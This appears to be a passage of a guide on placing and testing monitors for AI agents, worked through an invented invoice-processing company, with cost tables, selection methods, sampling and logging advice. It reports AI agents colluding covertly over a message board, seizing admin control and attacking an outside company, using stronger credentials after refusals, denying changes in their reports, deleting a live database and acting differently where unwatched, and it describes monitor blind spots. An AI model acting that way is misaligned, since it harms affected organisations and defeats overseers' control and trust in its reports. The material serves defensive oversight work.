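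On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the service down. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI took it offline and tightened access. But the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents started a new board the next day. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, 22 days after the June alarm and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

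The June monitor worked, but the people who reviewed its alarm missed the problem. They seem to have treated the alarm as a question about one test, when the important fact was that agents meant to be separate were working together.

### What traffic between agents would have shown

The volume of messages was an obvious sign. METR counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages in the three hours after the first message on the July board. Isolated agents should exchange no messages, so even the first few deserved an alarm. A monitor could have counted how many agents were reading entries written by other agents, without having to understand the messages.

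Such a count is far cheaper than reading the messages. The part of the service that held the board contained about 20 million entries, most of which were not messages. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI processing over six days to analyse the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, and its staff still had to accept much of the analysis without checking it.

Another sign was how quickly the behaviour spread. On the morning of 11 July, the share of active board members taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. One agent might contact an outside company by accident, but hundreds doing so on the same morning must have a common cause. A chart of new destinations across all runs would have shown the surge.

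Some runs made sense only when read alongside others. Agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the group. Such a run looks, on its own, like an agent breaking its equipment for no reason, but the messages show that another agent asked it to. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR traced assignments in nine cases to a single coordinating agent.

Counting actions across all agents can also reveal activity that looks small for each agent. California is suing OpenAI over the attack and alleges 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). That averages about 25 actions per agent across 700 agents, which a limit on each agent might well have allowed.

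Single-agent checks might still have worked. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, and it maintains in its report that those would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The agents' reasoning was often frank enough for a monitor reading one run to raise an alarm. Monitoring traffic between agents would have shown responders one coordinated event instead of hundreds of separate oddities. It would also have been a better source of warnings than the agents themselves, because METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent alerted anyone.

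### Patterns in the invoice agent's work

The invented company can choose the view for each pattern by asking which records someone would need side by side to recognise it:

| Pattern | Smallest view that shows it | What links the records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent creates an order after a block, then pays against it | One run | Task number |
| A long task drifts away from an instruction given at the start | One run | Task number |
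| One run changes a bank account and a later run pays into it | Two runs | Supplier and account number |
| A supplier overcharges slightly on every invoice | Many runs for one supplier | Supplier number and a running total |
| The agent sends fewer doubtful cases to the queue after a change of model | All runs | Date and model version |
| Two agents each pay part of the same bill, both under the limit | Several agents | Invoice number and a shared total |
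| One agent follows instructions that another left in a comment field | Several agents | Who wrote the entry and who read it |

Each monitor should get only the data it needs to detect its pattern. A model that reads a month of runs to find an order created after a block would cost far more than one that reads a single run, and would have more chances to raise a false alarm. Most patterns that span several runs do not need a model. For example, code can match the bank change of 3 March to the payment of 12 March by account number, as long as both records include it.

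The last two rows matter only if the company has several agents, such as one for supplier records and another for payments. It should then list the ways the agents are allowed to communicate. For example, the records agent might be allowed to pass on only a supplier number and a status, such as "bank details confirmed". An alarm should then go off if the payment agent reads any free text written by the records agent, whatever the text contains, because this never normally happens.

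Someone must have the authority to pause all the agents at once. If different managers oversee the records agent and the payment agent, each may see one odd event and decide that the work can continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

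## Choosing a set of monitors on a limited budget

The invented company could put a monitor at every point described so far, but its one reviewer could not keep up with all the alarms. The table compares the points and their monthly costs to the company, at €10 a review.

| Where the monitor sits | How early it warns | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | Before the agent acts | A model's fee for reading each text, and good invoices held up by false alarms | Plain fraud with no hidden instruction |
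| Permission requests and blocked actions | Usually before any harm | About 50 reviews, or €500 | Anything the agent already has permission to do |
| Bank-detail changes | Often days before the loss | About 10 reviews, or €100 | Duplicates, wrong amounts, account numbers that arrive another way |
| Exception queue | The same day for a big change in the count, a month for a smaller one | About 400 reviews, which the company needs anyway | Doubtful cases the agent settles alone |
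| Outgoing messages | Just before sending | 300 reviews, or €3,000 | Payment errors, and leaks that look routine |
| Payment release | Just before the loss | About 108 reviews, or €1,300 with checking fees | Payments that look normal because the fault came earlier |
| Whole runs | During the run or soon after it | €1,000 to read each run once, plus reviews | Patterns spread over several runs |
| Many runs or several agents | Hours to weeks | Little for counts, a lot for reading messages | A single bad action |
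| Complaints | Often weeks after the loss | About 26 reviews, or €260 | Errors that benefit whoever receives them |

How early an alarm comes depends on the kind of monitor as well as where it sits in the workflow. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated coding runs based on 127 incident patterns, with the first bad step marked in each bad run. A set of 847 fixed rules flagged 86% of the bad runs, but the first alarm came at the bad step or within the next three in only 23% of those, which is no better than random timing. Most of the rules' alarms went off before the agent had done anything wrong. A monitor that judged what each step meant, instead of matching patterns, scored 89% on the same timing measure.

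That score counts only the runs a monitor flagged, so a monitor could score well and still miss many bad runs. The 86% is also misleading. A company that recorded only whether the rules flagged each bad run would count many false alarms as catches because those runs later went wrong.

### The best pair is not the two best monitors

The value of a monitor by itself, which depends on how often each failure happens, the chance of catching it and the loss still avoidable, does not show what it adds to the others. Suppose the invented company loses €130,000 a month in three ways and is considering four monitors:

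| Monitor | Bad bank changes (€80,000) | Duplicate payments (€20,000) | Data sent out (€30,000) | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment release | 80% | 60% | 0% | €76,000 |
| Bank-detail changes | 80% | 0% | 0% | €64,000 |
| Permission requests and blocked actions | 30% | 0% | 30% | €33,000 |
| Outgoing mail | 0% | 0% | 70% | €21,000 |

If the company can afford only two monitors and picks the obvious pair, the top two rows, the pair will be worth less than the €140,000 their values add up to. Both monitors catch bad bank changes, and many of the changes will be the same ones, so the sum counts those twice. That is why it exceeds the company's total losses.

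If the catches are independent, the release monitor misses 20% of the bad changes and the bank-detail monitor catches 80% of those. Together they catch 96%, or €76,800 of the €80,000. With the €12,000 of duplicates that the release monitor catches, the pair prevents €88,800. The same calculation for every pair gives:

| Pair | Bad bank changes | Duplicates | Data sent out | Total prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
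| Release and outgoing mail | €64,000 | €12,000 | €21,000 | €97,000 |
| Release and blocked actions | €68,800 | €12,000 | €9,000 | €89,800 |
| Release and bank details | €76,800 | €12,000 | €0 | €88,800 |
| Bank details and outgoing mail | €64,000 | €0 | €21,000 | €85,000 |
| Bank details and blocked actions | €68,800 | €0 | €9,000 | €77,800 |
| Blocked actions and outgoing mail | €24,000 | €0 | €23,700 | €47,700 |

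The best pair is the payment-release monitor and the outgoing-mail monitor, although the latter has the lowest value of the four on its own. Most of the data leaks can be caught only in outgoing mail, and monitoring payment release doesn't make the mail monitor less useful. The blocked-actions monitor is also a slightly better partner for the payment-release monitor than the bank-detail monitor is, although alone it prevents only half as much as the bank-detail monitor.

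Independence is a strong assumption, but this result depends little on it. If the bank-detail monitor caught every bad change that the release monitor missed, that pair would still prevent only €92,000 in losses. The monitor on blocked actions would overtake the one on outgoing mail only if it caught more than three-quarters of the bad changes that the release monitor misses, compared with 30% under independence. It is therefore worth measuring what share of one monitor's misses the other catches.

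For monitors built on AI models, that share is probably lower than their separate catch rates suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A company that buys the two most accurate models available may therefore get less of a second opinion than it expects. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a panel of nine leading models from seven model families that together carried only about two independent votes. The usual formula for this is:

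*independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between them. When *r* is about 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes, and a thousand would be equivalent to only 2.3.

Measuring how much the misses of each pair of monitors overlap isn't enough to choose a set of three or more. Suppose each of three monitors misses 20% of bad cases, and the two monitors in any pair both miss 4%. All three might miss the same 4%, or there might be no case that all three miss. The company should keep a list of known bad cases with a column for each monitor, so that it can count what any set would have caught.

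Two monitors can also share a blind spot because of where they are attached. *guardscope* (2026), a measurement of which actions an agent's controls check, describes gateways that intercept traffic between an agent and its tools, as well as monitors that watch from outside the agent's program. Two monitors on the same gateway will both miss any action that doesn't pass through it, however good they are.

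The number of alarms a monitor raises also doesn't show how much it contributes. In the audit experiment by Boston and colleagues, one monitor raised 10,057 of the 10,453 findings, but all of its findings came from one defect, a component that read every kind of document as an invoice. The findings after the first few added almost no information.

### Adding one monitor at a time

A simple way to build a set is to start with the most valuable monitor and keep adding the one that prevents the most further loss. Computer scientists call this a greedy method. The invented company would start with the monitor on payment release, which prevents €76,000 in losses. It would next add the monitor on outgoing mail, which prevents a further €21,000, compared with €13,800 for blocked actions and €12,800 for bank details. The bank-detail monitor comes third, still adding €12,800, and the monitor on blocked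 actions comes last, adding €3,660. All four together prevent €113,460.

The monitor on blocked actions is worth €33,000 on its own but only a ninth of that when added as the fourth monitor, because the other three already catch most of what it would find. A new monitor adds less value the more monitors a company already has.

When returns diminish, the greedy method is guaranteed to achieve at least about 63% of the best possible value. Suppose the company may choose *k* monitors. At any stage, adding all *k* monitors of the best set would close the gap between what the company has and the best possible value. Because returns diminish, at least one of them must close 1/*k* of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After *k* choices, the remaining gap is at most:

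*(1 − 1/k)ᵏ*

A greedy choice of two monitors achieves at least 75% of the best pair's value. As the number of monitors *k* grows, this guarantee falls toward 63%.

The greedy method can miss the best set of monitors. Suppose a company loses €50,000 to each of two types of error and can afford two monitors. A general monitor catches 60% of both types, and two specialised monitors each catch all of one type. The greedy method picks the general monitor first because it prevents €60,000 of losses, then adds a specialised one for a total of €80,000. The two specialised monitors together would have prevented all €100,000.

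The guarantee also has conditions that a real company may not meet:

- Adding a monitor must never make things worse. It can, if its false alarms take up the time a reviewer needs for another monitor's real ones.
- Returns must diminish. They don't when two monitors work only together, as when one records which account numbers arrived by email and the other sees which accounts get paid. The company can treat such a pair as a single candidate.
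- The limit must be on the number of monitors, which in effect means they all cost the same.

The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the estimates used to choose the monitors. If the company's €80,000 estimate is wrong, the greedy method will choose monitors based on the wrong losses.

The cost condition matters most for the invented company. Release and outgoing mail are the best pair of monitors, but they cost €4,300 a month. Release, bank details and blocked actions together cost €1,900 and prevent €98,760 in losses, slightly more than the pair does. Adding outgoing mail would prevent another €14,700 for €3,000, so all four monitors are worth their cost. Money therefore isn't the real limit, but reviewers' time may be. If the reviewer has room for only 200 more cases a month, the three cheaper monitors fit, with 168 cases between them, but the 300 messages held by the outgoing mail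 monitor don't.

When monitors differ in cost, choosing them by how much loss they prevent per euro can give a very poor result. Suppose the budget is €1,000, one monitor costs €10 and prevents €500 of losses, and another costs €1,000 and prevents €40,000. The first prevents more per euro (€50 rather than €40), but buying it leaves too little for the second.

*Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* (Leskovec, Krause and colleagues, 2007) addresses this problem for placing sensors in a water system to detect contamination early and for choosing which blogs to read to learn of stories before they spread. The solution is to run the greedy method twice, once by added value and once by added value per unit of cost, and keep the better result. This guarantees about 32% of the best value possible within the budget, half the usual figure, though results in practice are often much closer to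 the best.

Skipping unnecessary recalculations made the method up to 700 times faster. A candidate's added value can only shrink as the set grows, so its old value is an upper limit. If the leading candidate's recalculated value is still higher than the others' old values, the others don't need to be recalculated. The invented company can try all 16 combinations of its four monitors in a spreadsheet, so this shortcut would save it time only if each estimate required a new round of tests.

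In the water network study, the sensors that detected the most contaminations were spread across the network, while those that protected the most people were clustered in densely populated areas. The invented company must also choose between catching the most bad actions and preventing the most loss, and the two aims could lead to different monitors.

Leskovec and colleagues also chose blogs using the first half of a year's data and tested the choice on the second half. When they limited the total number of posts to read, the method picked many small blogs that had caught stories in the first half but did poorly in the second. A company that chooses monitors to fit last year's ten incidents could make the same mistake. It can check by choosing monitors based on half the incidents and counting how many of the other half they would have caught.

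### Where factories put inspectors

Factory planners have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. Inspecting after every machine keeps the cost of scrap and repairs low, but the inspections cost money and slow the line. Inspecting only at the end wastes work on items that were already defective. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) considers plans that vary both where items are inspected and what share of them is inspected. It shows that the cheapest plan is, broadly, to inspect either every item or none at each point.

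The number of possible plans for placing inspections doubles with each added workstation. Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, count more than two million plans for 21 workstations and estimate that their program would need 180 hours to try every plan for 20. Most of the models they reviewed covered only three to five workstations.

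*Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (White, 1969) introduced a much faster method, and *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit* (Raviv, 2012) extended it to lines that send faulty items back for rework. The method treats the line as a road on which every stop is an inspection. A hop from machine 2 to machine 5 means inspecting after each of them and nowhere in between, and its length is the total cost of the work and inspection on that stretch. The shortest route from one end to the other is then the cheapest plan. For 20 machines, a computer has to work out a few hundred hops instead of a million plans.

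The shortcut works in Raviv's model because each inspection finds every defect made since the last one, so what happened on earlier hops makes no difference. It fails for a monitor that misses 20% of bad cases, because the missed cases continue through the workflow and change how useful the next monitor is. More than half the models that Shetwan and colleagues classified assume that inspectors never make mistakes.

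Some researchers did allow for inspectors' mistakes. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (Eppen and Hurst, 1974) found that each stage usually, but not always, has one range of conditions in which inspection is worthwhile and one in which it isn't. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (Ballou and Pazer, 1982) distinguished inspectors with a known, constant error rate from erratic ones. An AI monitor checking routine payments might come close to the first kind. A reviewer whose attention falls as the queue grows is erratic, so a plan that relies on one should allow for times when the reviewer misses more errors than usual.

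Raviv also points out that these models deal with random defects on a line that is otherwise running normally. Detecting that a machine has gone wrong is a separate task. An update to the agent's model could change every error rate at once, and a set of monitors chosen from last month's rates would no longer be the best one. The company would still need its control charts to detect the change.

### Choosing stages by the information they add

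*AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a factory method to systems of several AI agents. The method, called stream of variation, models how an error at one machine spreads down the line. Unlike machines on a factory line, which work in a fixed order, agents may pass work back and forth.

They divide a run into stages, such as finding information, reasoning about it and writing the answer. Two equations describe each stage *k*:

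*xₖ = Fₖxₖ₋₁ + Bₖuₖ + Hₖzₖ + wₖ*

*yₖ = Cₖxₖ + vₖ*

Here *x* is the hidden state of the work, including any errors in it. *F* sets how much of the previous state carries over, *u* is the information the stage receives, and *B* sets how that information affects the state. A new error *z* enters through *H*. The output *y* shows the part of the state that *C* makes visible, and *w* and *v* are random noise. Each term can stand for several numbers.

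If 90% of an error carries over at each stage, an error of size 10 measures 9 at the next stage and 8.1 at the one after. A stage that checks the work would carry over much less of the error. Zhang and colleagues fit the model to runs that went well, so that it predicts what each stage should output. When a run fails, they compare the actual outputs with the predictions and look for the stage whose error, carried forward, best explains all the differences.

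The same model can suggest where to observe. Each stage's output carries a certain amount of information about the possible errors, and the method looks for the set of at most *b* stages with the highest score:

*score = log det(I₁ + I₂ + … + ηI)*

*I₁*, *I₂* and so on are tables of the information from each chosen stage, and *ηI* is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant, *det*, is high only when the chosen stages together provide information about every kind of error.

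Suppose an agent makes two kinds of error, retrieval errors and reasoning errors. Outputs A and B have 9 and 8 units of information about retrieval errors, and output C has 2 units about reasoning errors. In this simple case, the determinant is found by adding a constant of 1 to the total for each kind of error and multiplying the results. A and B together score log(18 × 1), or 2.9, while A and C score log(10 × 3), or 3.4. C is a better addition to A than B is, although it has a quarter of B's information, for the same reason that outgoing mail was a better partner for payment release than bank details.

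Zhang and colleagues tested this selection on two sets of runs. In runs from Magentic-One, a system in which a lead agent directs specialists, observing 10% of the stages was as good for locating errors as observing all of them. The method needed much wider coverage on BFCL, where a single agent makes a series of tool calls. A company using this method can't assume that 10% will be enough for its own process.

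They also hid the outputs of one agent at a time. On Magentic-One, hiding the web-search agent's outputs harmed the diagnosis most. On a third dataset, AEGIS, which has five agents, hiding agent 4's outputs harmed it most, but hiding those of agent 1 or agent 5 improved it, because they had obscured the signs of the error. This violates the condition that adding an observation never makes things worse. The company should therefore test the effect of removing monitors as well as adding them.

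The results are of limited use for catching misbehaviour. The method starts with a run known to have failed and locates the source of the failure. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it can tell that an agent is misbehaving. Most of the BFCL failures were ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong value in a tool call or a missing call. A run in which the agent successfully pays a fraudster might not count as a failure.

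The method named the right step in only 39% of the failed runs from Magentic-One and 38% of those from BFCL, even when it observed every stage. Asking GPT-5.5 to read the runs was less accurate, at 32% and 17% at best. So a method that matches full observation with 10% of the stages still names the wrong step most of the time. The datasets were also small, with 54 failed runs from Magentic-One and 103 from BFCL. Zhang and colleagues note that no benchmark yet exists for placing monitors on a limited budget.

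After an incident, the invented company could use the method to learn which records would have distinguished the possible causes. In the March fraud, the payment record would not show whether the agent had misread an account number or correctly copied one that belonged to a fraudster. A record of where the number came from would show which had happened, but a second record of the payment would add nothing.

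### Cheap checks that trigger costly ones

A budget goes further if a cheap check decides which cases an expensive one examines. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement, called a cascade, to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a low-cost first layer quickly rejected the vast majority of negative examples. The cost is:

*cost per action = cheap check + share passed on × costly check*

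A cheap check that passes on fewer cases saves more, but it may also drop more of the bad ones.

Using free rules to choose which calls a model reads may lose more money than it saves. Suppose the invented company pays €0.02 for a model to read each of the agent's 100,000 monthly tool calls, and this prevents €50,000 in losses. If the rules sent the model only 26% of the calls, the bill would fall from €2,000 to €520, a saving of €1,480. But if they missed just 3% of the bad calls, the extra losses would be €1,500, slightly more than the saving. If they missed 14%, the share of bad runs that the rules in *StepShield* missed, the extra losses would be €7,000.

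Using a cheaper model may be a better way to save money. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that the price of the text a monitor reads and writes varies roughly tenfold between model tiers, and cites work in which monitors that read a run in sequence still performed well on cheap models. Moving to the cheapest tier would save more than the cascade, and a model would still read every call. The company would have to test whether the cheaper model misses more.

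Cascades make much more sense when the costly check is a person. Reviewing all 100,000 calls at €10 each would cost €1 million a month, so something has to choose which calls the person reviews.

It also matters which cases the cheap check escalates to the more expensive one. Claude Code's two-stage classifier escalates only the calls its first stage flags. Another option is to escalate the cases the cheap check is least sure about, including some it would have allowed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested this with probes, which read a model's internal calculations. In one comparison, a language model that examined only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain did as well as the same model examining all of them. A company that rents its agent's model usually can't attach a probe, but any check that produces a score can escalate the cases with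 mid-range scores.

A cascade is also less useful if both checks make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a cheap judge with expensive ones and found them wrong in the same places. In that situation, a second check adds little accuracy, and the company might as well use the cheap check alone and spend the savings on monitoring another point in the workflow.

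### Random samples of unwatched points

All these methods cover only failures the company already knows about. A point with no monitor raises no alarms, so its losses can look like zero and it will never be chosen. The company should therefore spend part of the budget on reading randomly chosen actions at unmonitored points. Partial checks were of little use in Lindsay and Bishop's factory model because it assumed the defect rates were known, but the invented company has to find out its own.

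If reviewers read *n* random actions, recognise every bad one and find none, the true rate of bad actions could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 100 matched invoices, that upper limit is 3%. After six months and 600 invoices, it is 0.5%, which would still allow 50 bad matches a month among the company's 10,000.

The company can read a larger share of the big invoices, provided it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 500 invoices a month are over €20,000, and the company reads 10% of them and 0.5% of the other 9,500, or about 98 in total. Each large invoice in the sample then stands for ten, and each small one for 200. If two of the large ones turn out to be bad and none of the small ones do, the best estimate is about 20 bad invoices a month, all of them large. Applying the sample's 2% rate to all 10,000 invoices would wrongly give 200.

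At €10 each, 100 reviews a month cost €1,000, and the losses they prevent directly may be far smaller. Most of their value comes from showing the company where to add a monitor. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an unwatched point is losing €20,000 a month. If the sample would reveal that loss and a new monitor would then prevent 70% of it, the expected saving is €1,400 a month, before the cost of the new monitor. Once the company has done enough reviews to conclude that a large hidden loss is unlikely at that point, it can move most of them to another unwatched point.

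A program outside the agent's control should draw the sample from the complete log, not from a list that the agent supplies. An agent may learn where it is watched and behave differently elsewhere, so the company should keep taking a small random sample at every point it doesn't otherwise monitor, even those that have shown no problems for months.

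## Testing the monitors and moving them

The invented company chose its monitors using guessed catch rates. Before it relies on a monitor, it should test how many bad cases set off the alarm, how many good ones do, and whether anyone responds in time. It will have to repeat these tests because a new model or tool can leave a good monitor in the wrong place.

### Replaying past incidents

The cheapest test uses incidents the company already knows about. Someone feeds the recorded actions to each monitor in order, with only the evidence available at the time, and notes when each one raises an alarm. For the March fraud, the results might look like this:

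| Source of the alarm | First alarm | Delay | Could the company still stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-detail monitor | 3 March | Minutes | Yes |
| Call-back rule at release | 12 March | 9 days | Yes |
| Supplier's monthly statement | 31 March | 28 days | No |
| Supplier's complaint | 14 April | 42 days | No |

The replay should continue after the first alarm so that the company learns whether the release check would catch the fraud when the bank-detail monitor is down.

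Recorded actions can't show what the agent would have done if one of them had been blocked. To find out, the company has to put the agent back in the same situation, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but the agent may not misbehave the second time.

A company also loses an incident as an independent test once it uses that incident to adjust a monitor. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an evaluation of a program that finds unapproved agents on company computers, reports corrections to the program after some test cases exposed its faults. The paper no longer counts those cases as independent tests, because they show only that the corrections work. The invented company should therefore set aside five of its ten past incidents for testing before it adjusts any rules.

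### Seeding tests at each step

Seeded tests can supply far more cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers run them and measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows. Pistillo and colleagues found that AI companies had tested their monitors in a similar way but had published no comparable test of the people who review the alarms.

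The company should insert bad cases at several steps. A fake email about a new bank account tests the whole process, but if the agent refuses 50 of 60 such emails, the bank-detail monitor is tested only ten times. The company should therefore also enter bad changes directly in the supplier file and bad payments directly in the payment file. The test accounts should belong to the company, and the payment system should refuse to pay them.

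The person who writes the tests should not know the monitor's rules. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for simulated tasks, along with checks to detect when something the programs relied on had changed. In a video game, the checks missed 39% of the failures caused by changes the researchers had written themselves and 59% of those caused by changes from separate AI sessions that had not seen the programs. The second figure has a 95% interval of 35% to 80%, so chance could explain the gap, but writing tests without seeing the rules takes no extra work.

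Even good seeded tests probably overstate the catch rate, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A genuine invoice with one altered detail is harder to recognise as a test than an invented one.

### How many tests are enough

The 17% miss rate of Claude Code's classifier came from 52 overeager actions, of which it missed about nine. For a measured rate *p* in *n* tests, a common formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates compatible with the result:

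*limits = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

At 95% confidence (*z* = 1.96), the limits on the miss rate for nine misses in 52 are about 9% and 30%. With €80,000 of bad bank changes a month, the invented company would lose between about €7,500 and €24,000 a month.

A perfect score also leaves room for misses. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is *(1 − m)ⁿ*. At a 5% miss rate, that chance first drops below 5% at 59 tests, so it takes about 60 tests without a miss to support a claim that the rate is below 5%. One miss raises the number to 93:

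| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A strict pass mark also rejects good monitors. If passing requires catching all 60 bad cases in a test, a monitor with a true miss rate of only 2% has a 70% chance of failing.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In its collection of public reports about AI agents, 81 of 336 records in one group (24%) involved actual harm. The 95% interval was 20% to 29% when the researchers treated the records as independent, and 15% to 38% when they allowed for several records coming from the same source. Similarly, sixty fake invoices made from one template, with only the supplier's name changed, might be little better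 than a single test.

To compare two monitors, the company should run both on the same cases and look at those that only one of them caught. If there are six such cases and one monitor caught all six, a result that lopsided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

### Running a monitor silently first

Seeded tests measure how often a monitor misses a problem. To measure false alarms, the company can run a new monitor on real work for a month without letting it block anything. The existing checks stay on, and someone reads the new alarms each day in case one is real.

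A month of payments is enough to estimate the monitor's false alarm rate precisely. If it flags 100 of about 10,000 good payments, the rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%. The estimate for bank changes is less precise, since two false alarms among 190 good changes are compatible with a rate from 0.3% to 3.8%.

A silent gate may also raise fewer alarms than a working one, because an agent whose good action is blocked may try it again in another form and set off a second alarm. The company should therefore switch the gate on for a small share of invoices before applying it to all of them.

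### Timing the whole response

For every test, the company should record when the bad action happened, when each monitor first raised an alarm, when the review started and when someone stopped the harm. Pistillo and colleagues divide the total delay in the same way, into the time before the alarm, the wait for a reviewer, and the time from review to repair.

In one reported incident, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began the review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes. The company would have gained much more by finding out why it took so long to stop the run. The reviewer may have needed someone else's permission.

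The company should also record which monitor fired first in each test. If one monitor never fires first and never catches a case alone, its budget may be better spent at another step.

### Monitors that never fire or always fire

A monitor that never fires may have nothing to find, but it may also be broken or in the wrong place. Even false alarms are useful evidence that it is working. With a 1% false alarm rate and 200 bank changes a month, the invented company's monitor should raise about two alarms a month even if every change is legitimate. If it is working, the chance of no alarms in three months is about one in 400.

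| Behaviour | Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Never fires | It is broken | Send it a case it must flag every working day, and compare the number of actions it checked with the number in the bank's or supplier system's own records |
| Never fires | It is in the wrong place | Start a bad case at the beginning of the workflow and see whether it reaches payment without passing the monitor, or passes it without the evidence the monitor needs |
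| Never fires | Nothing is wrong | Have a person read a random sample of the actions it passed |
| Always fires | The process has a fault that affects every case | Repair the fault and see whether the alarms stop |
| Always fires | The monitor or its set-up is wrong | Give it a case that someone has checked by hand and knows to be good |
| Always fires | The rule describes normal work | Count how many of the last 50 alarms led anyone to do something, and narrow the rule |

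Variation in the number of alarms can help diagnose a monitor that always fires. Boston and colleagues measured it by dividing the standard deviation of the findings per run by their average. The result was 0.02 for the monitor that raised about 46 findings in every run, which suggested one fixed cause. It was 1.25 for the monitors that compared runs with one another, because most runs produced no finding and some produced one or two. A steady count doesn't show whether the fault is in the process or in the monitor, so the company still needs someone to check the case by hand.

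### When to test again

*Beyond Component Testing (2026)* treats it as an open research problem which changes to an agent's memory, tools, workload or behaviour should trigger new tests. Until there is better evidence, the invented company could use this list:

| Change | What may go wrong | Test to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, in the agent or the monitor | The agent sends fewer cases to a person, or both models make the same mistakes | Seeded tests at every step |
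| A new tool | Actions reach the bank or a supplier without passing a monitor | A bad case sent through the new tool |
| Wider access | Permission requests stop because the agent no longer has to ask | Seeded misuse of each new permission |
| Longer runs | Review at the end of the run comes too late | Replay of a long run, timing the first alarm |
| An exception rate outside its limits | The agent settles doubtful cases alone | A random sample of paid invoices |
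| An incident that an outsider found | Every monitor missed it, or nobody acted on the alarm | Replay of the incident |

Longer runs had this effect at OpenAI, which then added its whole-run monitor. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports a different kind of gap. One version of its program found none of the agents whose AI provider used a shared content-delivery network, a service that carries web traffic for many companies. A company relying on that version would have stopped detecting its own agents after switching to such a provider, even if the agents' behaviour had not changed.

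The experiment by Cao and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence. After the agents' programs had reached high scores, the researchers changed their environment, for example by altering what a response from another program meant. In four of the five simulated settings, the checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52% to 89% of the resulting failures. The programs kept taking valid actions, so nothing looked wrong.

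In three of the settings, a simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their normal number missed only 7% to 9% of failures. That rule needs a reliable count of successes. In a setting where the program compiled a daily report and had no way to check whether it was correct, a general statistical monitor missed 61% of failures. A payment to a fraudster is similarly hard to recognize as a failure, and can be detected only with an outside record such as the supplier's statement.

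The checks improved greatly when Codex was told that only an alarm would call it back to make repairs. In the report-writing task, misses among new programs fell from 95% to zero. Three open models given the same information still missed most failures in that task. A company that asks an agent to write monitoring code should explain what the code is for, but it should still test the code.

Statistical monitors also need a new baseline after a change. In three settings where the program still worked, the general monitor in the experiment raised alarms on 52% to 69% of the altered cases because it reacted to any change.

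Tighter access can require new tests too. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small AI models database tasks with restricted permissions. In 24 of 4,032 trials, the agent used a more powerful credential it had come across, usually after a refusal.

The company should also check what access an agent actually has, which may be wider than anyone intended. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several incidents that began with an unintended opening, such as an internet connection. The incidents it lists include three in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' live systems. One of these three went unnoticed for months.

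### What the log must contain

Replaying an incident requires a record of what the agent did and what it knew at the time. For each step, the log should include:

- the time, the task number, and the versions of the agent and model;
- the instructions and the material the agent had read;
- the tool call, with its exact contents and result;
- the identity the agent used and the permissions it had;
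- each monitor's version and verdict, and the reviewer's decision.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds the organisational background, such as recent design changes and approval rules. In the March fraud, the log might show that the agent followed its instructions exactly, but an investigator would also need to know that nobody had required a call-back.

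The log should not depend on the agent's own report. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, the agent left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, mostly because it ran out of turns first. In at least 4% of the reports it did write, the agent missed or denied the change. These rates may not apply to a stronger agent, because the experiment used small models and allowed only 15 turns. But any agent can crash before it reports.

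Kaya and colleagues also recount a case from February 2026 in which a coding agent deleted a live database and its automatic backups. The data was recovered from a copy the hosting provider kept internally. A log needs to be separate from the agent in the same way, with records that come straight from the bank and the other systems. *AgentSpy* (2026) similarly records the behaviour of programming agents at the level of the computer system.

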